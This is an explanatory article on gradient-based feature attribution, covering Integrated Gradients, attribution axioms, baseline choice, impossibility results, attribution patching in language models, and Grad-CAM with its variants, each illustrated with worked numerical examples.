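Gradient × Input multiplies each feature i by its derivative, giving xi · ∂f/∂xi. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, it began as a way to make heatmaps sharper. The saturated feature still scores only 1 · 0.034 = 0.034, because the method uses the derivative only at the input, where the curve is flat.

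Integrated Gradients also looks at the steep part. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image:

attribution of feature i = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Integrated Gradients averages the feature's derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change in value. With a baseline of 0, the average derivative of the saturating function between 0 and 1 is 0.993 and x changes by 1, so x gets an attribution of 0.993.

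A program approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. If it takes the derivative at the end of each step, a single step gives 0.034, the same as Gradient × Input. Twenty steps give 0.874 and 300 give 0.985. The attributions should add up to the difference between the two outputs, so the user can check whether there were enough steps by comparing the total with that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300 steps is usual, and each step requires one gradient computation.

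The two methods also differ when features interact. Let f = x1·x2, with an input of (10, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The derivative with respect to x1 is x2, and the derivative with respect to x2 is x1. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 = 10α and x2 = α, so the average derivatives are 0.5 for x1 and 5 for x2.

| Feature | Derivative at the input | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients |
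|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 10 | 1 | 10 · 1 = 10 | 10 · 0.5 = 5 |
| x2 = 1 | 10 | 1 · 10 = 10 | 1 · 5 = 5 |
| Sum | | 20 | 10 |

The output is 10, but the Gradient × Input attributions sum to 20. Each attribution is still meaningful because it equals the drop in output when that factor is set to zero, and these drops need not add up to the output. Integrated Gradients divides the output into two shares of 5, but neither share equals the effect of removing a factor.

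To test Integrated Gradients on photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues ranked the pixels of 150 images and erased the top tenth in small batches. The network's confidence fell further when they ranked the pixels with Integrated Gradients than with the plain gradient. They gave this result little weight because erasing pixels has side effects, and wrote in the 2017 paper that they could think of no experiment that separated a bad attribution from a misbehaving model or an artefact of the erasing. They therefore turned to axioms, rules that any reasonable attribution method should satisfy.

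### What the axioms demand

| Axiom | What it demands | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | No | Yes |
| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero | Yes | Yes |
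| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions | Yes | Yes |

The sensitivity axiom is poorly named, because it concerns the whole change from the baseline to the input, not the tiny change that a derivative describes. Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients violate the axiom, using the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so Gradient × Input is zero too. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the entire difference in output.

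Layer-wise relevance propagation and a related method, DeepLIFT, also avoid the problem of flat regions, by replacing the derivative at each unit with a ratio of larger differences. But the chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different attributions. These methods therefore do not satisfy implementation invariance, the requirement that such networks get the same attributions.

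A theorem from the economics of cost sharing identifies path methods, which add up derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input, as the ones that satisfy the axioms of completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. But averages over several paths can satisfy the axioms too, and Shapley values are such an average. The two methods can differ, for example on the function min(x1, x2), the smaller of two values, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives x1 the whole output of 1, since x1 is the smaller value all along the line, while Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who make this comparison, admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

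### The answer depends on the path

The product x1·x2 shows how much the choice of path can matter. If x1 rises from 0 to 10 first, the output stays at 0 because x2 is still 0, so x1's attribution is 0. When x2 then rises from 0 to 1, the output climbs to 10, and all of that is attributed to x2. In the opposite order, x1's attribution is 10 and x2's is 0. Both results are complete, as is the even split from moving both features together.

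Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, apply this freedom to biology. Suppose gene A controls gene B, and a model that predicts a cell's response from gene activity uses B but not A. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to B. Their method routes the path along the known causal links, so that part of B's change counts as an effect of A. On synthetic data with known causes, the resulting rankings came closest to the true causal effects. However, the method violates the dummy axiom, because A can now receive credit even when the model doesn't use it. That may be acceptable to a biologist looking for the upstream cause, but not for an audit of which inputs the model uses.

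### The answer depends on the baseline

The baseline can reverse a ranking even in a linear model, where the path makes no difference. Imagine a crude camera detector that looks at two pixels. One, x1, lies on a black camera, and the other, x2, lies on the white wall behind it. The detector measures the contrast between them:

score = 4·(x2 − x1)

With black as 0 and white as 1, the input is (0, 1) and the score is 4. Three plain images could serve as the baseline:

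| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Camera pixel x1 | Wall pixel x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The wall receives all the attribution with a black baseline, and the camera receives all of it with a white one. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline with a score near zero, but all three baselines meet that condition, and the attributions in every row sum to 4. Any other method that obeys completeness, dummy and linearity would give the same numbers, so switching to one would not resolve the conflict.

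The same thing happens in trained networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a photograph of a killer whale that a network classified correctly. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline left the black parts of the whale unmarked. In medical images, this could hide what a doctor is looking for. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for photographs of skin because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, and the method would assign almost no importance to a dark lesion.

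A network can use black as evidence, so the method can't always be defended by saying that the baseline represents missing information, which should get no credit. The same problem occurs with other kinds of data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal. With the usual all-zeros baseline, blood sugar would get no share of the predicted risk.

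Several other baselines exist, each with a weakness. A blurred copy of the picture is a natural choice, but it favours fine detail, since smooth areas look much the same before and after blurring. An image of random noise matches some pixels of the photograph by chance, and those pixels then get too little credit. Averaging over many baselines reduces this error. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) averages over a whole data set, so that no single colour is automatically unimportant. The user must still choose the data set, and that choice should be reported with the heatmap.

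### How far the axioms lead back to Gradient × Input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the axioms are too restrictive because they force every method that obeys them to resemble Gradient × Input. They derive this resemblance from completeness, dummy (which they call sensitivity) and linearity alone.

Start with a function that depends on a single feature. By the dummy axiom all the other features get zero, so by completeness this one gets the whole difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. A linear function is a sum of such functions. Linearity therefore fixes its attributions too: each weight times the distance of the feature from its baseline. Any smooth function equals its linear approximation at the input plus a remainder, and by linearity the attributions split in the same way:

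attribution of f = gradient × (input − baseline) + attribution of the remainder

With a zero baseline, the first term is Gradient × Input, which for x1·x2 at (10, 1) is 10 for each feature. The remainder is (x1 − 10)·(x2 − 1), which falls from 10 at the baseline to 0 at the input, so its attributions must sum to −10. Integrated Gradients splits the −10 evenly, so each feature gets 10 − 5 = 5.

How close a method stays to Gradient × Input depends on the size of the remainder's attribution. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, for pixel values between 0 and 1, it is at most

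L · d · M / 2

Here M is the function's greatest curvature, d is the number of inputs, and L limits how strongly the attribution method reacts to a change in the function. For a linear function, M is zero and the match is exact. For a colour photograph, d is 150,528, so even modest curvature allows a large remainder. ReLU networks also have kinks where the curvature is undefined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau smooth the kinks and let the smoothed network approach the original, but the bends get sharper as it does, which increases M and loosens the bound.

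They suggest that known faults of Gradient × Input, such as a tendency to behave like an edge detector, may carry over to every method that obeys the axioms. This is plausible for a network that is close to linear between the baseline and the input, but much less plausible under saturation. For 1 − exp(−5x), Gradient × Input contributes only 0.034 to the attribution, and the remainder contributes 0.96. Their proposal keeps only the linearity axiom and builds attributions from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version with two features, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature is held at its value and the other varies over its whole range.

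### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

If a loan applicant's income has a positive attribution, it is not safe to conclude that a higher income would improve the chances of approval. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any method that is complete and linear, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

Two models with a single input are enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1:

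Model A: f(x) = x

Model B: f(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x from there on

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness x gets an attribution of 1 in each. But the derivative at the input is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, so a small increase in x raises A's output and lowers B's. The attribution doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the total change in output from the baseline to the input.

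The general theorem assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number, some model has exactly that behaviour near the input and exactly that number as the feature's attribution. A user who sees only the attribution and must choose between two local behaviours therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing. For example, a rule guaranteed to recognise the first behaviour at least 70% of the time can't be guaranteed to recognise the second more than 30% of the time.

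This result limits what a user can infer from a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* wrongly summarises it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The result is compatible with completeness as a way of dividing up an output, but it shows that a feature's share of the output difference from a distant baseline is poor evidence about what happens close to the input.

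Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that attribution methods often fail outside the worst case too, including on networks trained on real data. The first is a calculation for the functions a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear method gives an attribution with the wrong sign at x = 1 in at least a quarter of cases. The second is a set of experiments on eight data sets. They trained ten networks on each, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing at identifying both whether to increase or decrease a feature and whether the network was sensitive to it at all.

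Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method tested, including the gradient, was close to guessing. Each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, but people usually read a heatmap by regions, so these results don't directly measure how misleading a bright patch is.

The theorems leave several options open. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient always shows correctly whether the output is sensitive to it. For linear models, the usual methods work. For larger changes in complicated models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on altered inputs. That takes many runs if there are many features, but testing changes to a loan applicant's income takes only a few and answers the applicant's actual question.

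### A gradient that stands in for an experiment

Researchers who study language models often decide in advance what the number should mean. They want to know which internal components, such as neurons or attention heads, produce a certain behaviour. An attention head passes information from one word position to another. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary".

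Activation patching answers the question by experiment. One runs the model on this sentence and on a variant with the names swapped, and records the component's activation in each. Then one runs the first sentence again with that single activation replaced by its value from the variant, and measures how much the score of the right answer changes. Every component needs a run of its own, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass. If a is the component's activation, δ is the change to its value in the other run, and M is the score, then:

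true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = gradient of M at a · δ

The estimate is the product of a gradient and a distance, with an activation in place of a pixel, so *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts it in the same family as Gradient × Input. The main difference is that the second sentence supplies the alternative value and the product estimates the effect of an intervention that researchers can carry out, so they can measure the estimate's error.

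Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, did so for 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of true effects. It ran from 7% to 69%. They also tried a correction that takes the curvature of the score into account, either once or in five smaller steps. Four of the combinations show how much the results varied:

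| Model and task | Plain estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-2, swapped names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, swapped names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The estimate can fail badly when the score saturates. Suppose the score depends on an activation as 1 − exp(−5a), and patching changes a from 1 to 0. The true effect is −0.993, but the estimate is −0.034. Adding the curvature term only improves it to −0.118, because the curve is nearly flat and nearly straight at a = 1. If patching instead changes a from 0 to 1, the estimate is 5, about five times the true effect. Such errors can make an important component look unimportant. Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, although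 its true effect ranked 7th.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the changed activation. When they corrected only for the curvature of the neuron itself, the error rose above 750%. An obvious possible cause later in the network is layer normalisation, which rescales activations throughout the network. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by comparing GPT-2 with a version retrained to work without it. Attribution patching was barely more accurate on the retrained version, so layer normalisation can't be the main cause.

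In some models, the estimates contain almost no information about the true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies both kinds of patching to models that control robots from camera images and written commands. In one model, π0.5, the estimates had a correlation of 0.089 with the true effects, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the experimenters changed the direction named in a command, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the true effect was negative.

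Measuring a true effect takes more computing time than estimating it, but researchers can measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that in GPT-2 four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that many errors within a single prompt had the same sign. They measured 256 neurons per layer exactly, some as a representative sample and the rest because their estimated effects were largest. They then shifted the remaining estimates by the median error of the representative sample. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

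Errors also tended to recur from one prompt to the next, so the researchers tried estimating each component's typical error on some prompts and subtracting it on others. On factual recall, this cut the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79%, but it increased the error by 52% on the swapped-names task in another model, Qwen2.5-7B.

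## Grad-CAM on a picture of a cat and a dog

Grad-CAM also multiplies gradients by activations inside a network, but combines the products into a heatmap of image regions. Its formula comes from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which uses no gradients. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues pointed out that some networks compute a class's score as a sum over positions in the image. In those networks, the terms of the sum already form a heatmap for the class.

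### A map inside the prediction

Let A_k(i, j) be the activation of feature map k at position (i, j) in the last convolutional layer, and let Z be the number of positions. The networks in question first average each feature map over all positions, a step known as global average pooling. They then multiply each average by a weight w_k, which belongs to the class, and add up the results:

score = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) · Σ_ij A_k(i, j)

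Both steps are sums, so their order doesn't matter:

score = (1/Z) · Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j) ]

The expression in square brackets has one value for each position. This grid of values is the class activation map, and its average is the score. (Zhou and colleagues add up the positions instead of averaging them, which only changes the scale. They also set the final layer's bias to zero, because it hardly affected accuracy.)

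In this example, a picture has a cat in the top left corner and a dog in the bottom right. The network's last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. Map 1 responds to the cat, with a value of 4 in the top left cell. Map 2 responds to the dog, with a value of 5 in the bottom right cell. All other cells are zero. For the cat score, the weights are 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2. For the dog score, they are −0.3 and 0.6.

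The averages of the two maps are 4/4 = 1 and 5/4 = 1.25. The cat score is therefore 0.5·1 − 0.2·1.25 = 0.25, and the dog score is −0.3·1 + 0.6·1.25 = 0.45, so the network labels the picture "dog". The class maps give the same scores:

| Position | Cat map | Dog map |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (cat) | 0.5·4 = 2 | −0.3·4 = −1.2 |
| Bottom right (dog) | −0.2·5 = −1 | 0.6·5 = 3 |
| Other two cells | 0 | 0 |
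| Average of the four cells | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The Grad-CAM maps fully account for how the scores follow from the last feature maps, but not for how the earlier layers produced the 4 and the 5. Each cell also depends on a region of the image larger than its own corner, so even a map that is exact for cells doesn't show exactly which pixels contributed to the score.

Different classes give different maps of the same photograph. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

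CAM works only for networks that end in this way. To apply it to VGGnet, a common classifier, Zhou and colleagues replaced the layers after the last convolutional layer with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the result further on 1.3 million photographs. The modified network's first choice was wrong for 33.4% of pictures, up from 31.2% for the original.

### When the final layers are more complicated

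An unmodified VGGnet passes its last feature maps through several fully connected layers with ReLU units in between. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every map, so no single number can serve as w_k. The ReLU units also combine evidence from different positions in ways that no map can divide up uniquely. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(a + b − 4), where a responds to an ear in one cell and b to whiskers in another. If a and b are both 3, the output is 2, but removing either the ear or the whiskers reduces it to 0. Each cell therefore seems responsible for the whole output, and the layer has no weights that determine how to divide it between them.

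Selvaraju and colleagues replace the missing weight with an average of derivatives. For a class with score y, the weight of feature map k is

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

They call this weight a "partial linearization" of the part of the network after the feature maps. Like the toy network's linear formulas, it may not hold far from the current activations. Averaging the derivatives also discards differences between positions, which can make the heatmap highlight the wrong place. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by keeping a separate derivative for each cell.

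Where CAM applies, the two methods agree. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the activation A_k(i, j) enters the score only through the term w_k · A_k(i, j) / Z. Its derivative is therefore

∂y/∂A_k(i, j) = w_k / Z

at every position. The average of Z equal numbers is the same number, so α_k = w_k / Z, and

Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j) = (1/Z) · Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j)

The right-hand side is the class activation map divided by Z. Software scales each heatmap to its own maximum before displaying it, which removes the factor of 1/Z. Zhou and colleagues use a sum instead of the average, so their derivative is w_k, without that factor.

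This proof is the best theoretical argument for Grad-CAM, but it covers only networks that don't need Grad-CAM. For all other networks, the averaged derivative is justified only by analogy, and we can only find out how well it works by testing it.

### The algorithm, step by step

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A_k of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
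2. Choose a class and compute the derivative of its score y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the derivatives over each map to get its weight α_k.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero: L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j) ).
5. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the image, scale it to run from 0 to 1, and lay it over the image in colour.

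For the cat and the dog, each derivative is the corresponding weight divided by four:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Weight α of map 1 | 0.125 | −0.075 |
| Weight α of map 2 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Top left before the ReLU | 0.125·4 = 0.5 | −0.075·4 = −0.3 |
| Bottom right before the ReLU | −0.05·5 = −0.25 | 0.15·5 = 0.75 |
| Top left after the ReLU | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right after the ReLU | 0 | 0.75 |

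The cat and dog heatmaps each mark only the animal they are named for. After scaling, both have a maximum of 1, so the viewer can't tell that the evidence for the dog was stronger.

### The ReLU, the enlargement and the choice of layer

Selvaraju and colleagues add the ReLU to show only what supports the class, and they expect negative cells to belong to other classes. This removes information from the heatmap. Before the ReLU, the two cat values sum to the cat score of 0.25. Afterwards they sum to 0.5, and the heatmap no longer shows that the dog cancelled half of the cat's contribution. Reversing the sign of the derivatives before step 3 reveals the discarded part. The cat's heatmap then marks the dog as the region whose removal would raise the cat score. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation.

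"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" also reports that removing the ReLU raised the error in locating objects on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 59.65% to 74.98%. Part of this increase may come from the scaling rather than from confusion between classes. If software rescales the cat's values of −0.25, 0 and 0.5 to run from 0 to 1, the two empty cells get a brightness of 0.33. Using the absolute value of each derivative slightly reduced the error, to 58.19%, but the heatmaps looked a little worse. Most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so marking the wrong animal hardly affects the error in this test.

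Software enlarges the grid of 14 by 14 cells to 224 by 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest four cells. Halfway between a cell of 0.5 and a neighbour of 0, the value is 0.25. This makes the heatmap smooth without adding information, so the edge of a coloured patch comes from the interpolation, not from the outline of the cat. The heatmap can also miss small or thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to train a program that outlines objects, the program missed some very thin bicycles, and they suspected that the coarse grid was the cause. In a picture of two people, the program outlined only the faces, perhaps because faces are the most distinctive part of a person.

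Selvaraju et al. recommend the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Its units respond to whole object parts, whereas earlier ones respond to local details, and it preserves spatial information that the fully connected layers lose. In both networks they examined, the "tiger cat" heatmap became steadily worse at earlier layers. The standard choice of layer therefore rests partly on which heatmaps look best, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

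### Drawing boxes around objects

The main numerical test used the ImageNet localisation task, in which a program must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues took an existing VGG-16 network, computed a heatmap for each predicted class, kept the pixels above 15% of the maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected region. Top-1 error is based only on the network's first choice of class, while for top-5 error a picture is correct if any of the first five choices has both the right class and a good enough box.

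| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error | Top-5 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% | 10.89% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% | 10.89% |
| CAM (altered network) | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% | 12.20% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat plain gradients. It was slightly better than CAM on top-1 and slightly worse on top-5. These scores depend partly on the network's accuracy, because a wrong class counts as an error however good the box is. Grad-CAM's network put the right class first for 69.62% of the pictures and got both class and box right for 43.49%, so its box was right for 62% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The same calculation gives 64% for CAM and 56% for plain gradients. CAM's boxes were therefore a little better than Grad-CAM's, and Grad-CAM led on top-1 because its network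 classified better.

A difference of two percentage points could have several causes, since Zhou and colleagues used a cut-off of 20% instead of 15% and a network with different final layers. They also found that max pooling, which takes the maximum of each feature map, gave a top-5 localisation error of 45.3%, compared with 43.0% for average pooling. Their explanation is that a network with average pooling can raise the score by responding to every distinctive part of an object, while with max pooling one part is enough.

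This test, like the earlier box-drawing test of plain gradients, measures how well heatmaps match the photographs, not how faithful they are to the network.

### Two tests with people

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps help people. In both of their studies, they showed participants Guided Grad-CAM and compared it with guided backpropagation alone. Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient method that produces pixel-level detail. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its output by the enlarged Grad-CAM map.

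The first study used pictures that contained exactly two kinds of object, with an explanation made for each kind. Forty-three workers recruited online saw the explanations and decided which of the two objects each one showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, so Grad-CAM evidently adds information about the class. Still, guessing would be right about half the time, so even with Guided Grad-CAM there were many explanations that people couldn't match to an object.

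The second study, on trust, compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet on pictures that both networks had classified correctly. Fifty-four workers saw an explanation from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16 and 1 meant "slightly more reliable". The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. People could therefore identify the more accurate network from the explanations, even though both networks had made the same predictions.

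However, guided backpropagation had already achieved most of this, and the study included only one pair of networks. If VGG-16 produced tidier pictures for some reason unrelated to its accuracy, the ratings would look the same. A convincing study would need many pairs, including some in which the less accurate network produced the tidier pictures.

### Covering parts of the picture

To test the heatmaps' faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared them with the results of occlusion. This method covers a patch of the image, runs the network again, and records how far the score falls. It repeats these steps with the patch in different positions until it has covered the whole image. Occlusion measures the effect of actually changing the input, but it requires a forward pass for every position of the patch.

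In the toy example, occlusion and Grad-CAM agree exactly. Suppose covering the cat sets the top left cell of map 1 to zero and changes nothing else. The cat score then falls from 0.25 to −0.25, a drop of 0.5. Covering the dog raises the cat score to 0.5, which counts as a drop of −0.25. These drops match Grad-CAM's two values before the ReLU. The agreement depends on the final layer being linear and on each patch affecting only one cell, and neither condition holds in a real network like VGG-16.

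On 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion was 0.254, where 1 means that both methods put the regions in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods. These results support that conclusion, but 0.254 is a low correlation, and a user could not rely on a Grad-CAM map to predict which regions matter most.

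Some of the disagreement with occlusion probably comes from the comparison itself rather than from Grad-CAM. CAM agreed with occlusion even less, although in its own network it divides the score exactly among the cells of the last layer. A patch introduces edges that were not in the photograph, and it changes every cell whose region it overlaps. The result also depends on the size of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried sizes from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and chose 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps, so this choice was also based on how the maps looked.

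### Doctors and nurses

In their most practical experiment, they trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on further pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, and the network was misclassifying female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The training data was unbalanced, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

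Selvaraju and colleagues added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy, and in the examples they show, its heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

Here the heatmap led to a suspicion that the researchers could check by counting pictures and retraining the network. This is a sound way to use a method whose faithfulness is uncertain, because the conclusion doesn't rest on the heatmap alone. The experiment had no control group, though. Someone who listed the misclassified pictures might have noticed the same pattern, and balancing the training pictures would probably have improved accuracy on a balanced test whatever the heatmaps had shown.

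### The airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to an adversarial image, which has been changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. The original photograph showed a boxer dog and a tiger cat. After the changes, VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability of more than 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" fell to less than 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

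This can happen in the toy network if the changes switch on a third feature map that adds 40 to the "airliner" score and nothing to the other two. The cat score is still 0.25 and its heatmap is the same as before, but softmax now gives the cat a probability of about 5·10⁻¹⁸. The heatmap still correctly explains the cat score, but that score now has almost no effect on the prediction. In VGG-16, the cat score itself may also have fallen. Dividing each heatmap by its maximum would hide that too, because a map with a hundredth of the original values would look the same.

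The experiment shows that the network still contained usable information about where the cat and the dog were, but it does not explain why the network answered "airliner". Explaining that would require at least the map for "airliner", and the published example includes only the cat and dog maps, which show no sign of trouble.

Grad-CAM can also produce a map for any chosen answer in a system that answers questions about pictures. In one test, the researchers asked such a system for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" marked the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked the cap. Both maps are sensible, but they don't show which answer the system gave.

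Differentiating the probability instead of the score would bring the other classes into the explanation. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves how the two kinds of map are related. If p_c is the probability of class c and E_c is its score-based Grad-CAM map before the ReLU, the probability-based map is

p_c · Σ p_k · (E_c − E_k), summed over all other classes k

The probability-based map marks places where the evidence for the chosen class exceeds the evidence for competing classes. In an example with a cat and a boxer dog, the score-based map for "tiger cat" wrongly covered the dog too, but the probability-based map did not.

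But the probability would be a poor choice for the airliner. When the network is almost certain, the probabilities of all the other classes are close to zero, so the formula shrinks the whole map towards zero. Cai found this with a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, which a network recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The score-based map highlighted the animal, but the probability-based map did not. To fix this, Cai differentiates the sum of the score and the logarithm of the probability.

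### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) designed *Grad-CAM++* to improve on Grad-CAM in images with several objects of the same class, such as three dogs, where Grad-CAM often marks only some of them. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells each have 15, 4 and 2 active cells. If the derivative is 1 in active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object almost vanishes. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative derivatives and multiplies each positive one by a coefficient meant to compensate for such differences in size. This gives all three maps in the example a weight of 1.

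The example depends on its assumption about the derivatives. In a network that ends with average pooling and a linear layer, every cell of a map has the same derivative, whether or not the cell is active, so the size of the object does not affect the weight.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found further problems. The derivation of the coefficients treats them as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the correct answer is α = x. The formula that most software uses is

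coefficient = 1 / (2 + s)

where s is the cell's derivative multiplied by the sum of all activations in the map. In VGG-16, s is usually small, so the coefficient is nearly always close to one half. For one picture, most values lay between 0.48 and 0.53. A constant factor has no effect on a scaled heatmap, and what remains is Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives removed. In rare cases s comes close to −2 and the coefficient explodes. Over 10,000 pictures, the extremes were about −1.4 million and 560,000.

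Score-CAM does not use gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that darkens everything outside the map's active region, and runs the masked image through the network. The resulting score for the chosen class determines the map's weight. In the toy network, the mask from map 1 leaves only the cat visible and gives a cat score of 0.5, while the mask from map 2 leaves only the dog and gives a cat score of −0.25. In Cai's description, the method then applies softmax to these scores, which gives weights of 0.68 and 0.32. The cat's heatmap is 0.68·4 = 2.7 at the top left and 0.32·5 = 1.6 at the bottom right. The dog remains visible in it because softmax weights are always positive, although larger differences between scores would make the dog fainter.

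Score-CAM measures what the network does with part of the image. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that, for all gradient and activation maps, high sensitivity or activation in a region does not establish that the region is sufficient evidence for the class. Score-CAM addresses this limitation, but it needs one forward pass for every feature map, and there are often hundreds. Cai reports that Score-CAM took more than 32 hours on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes.

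### Grad-CAM as an approximate Shapley value

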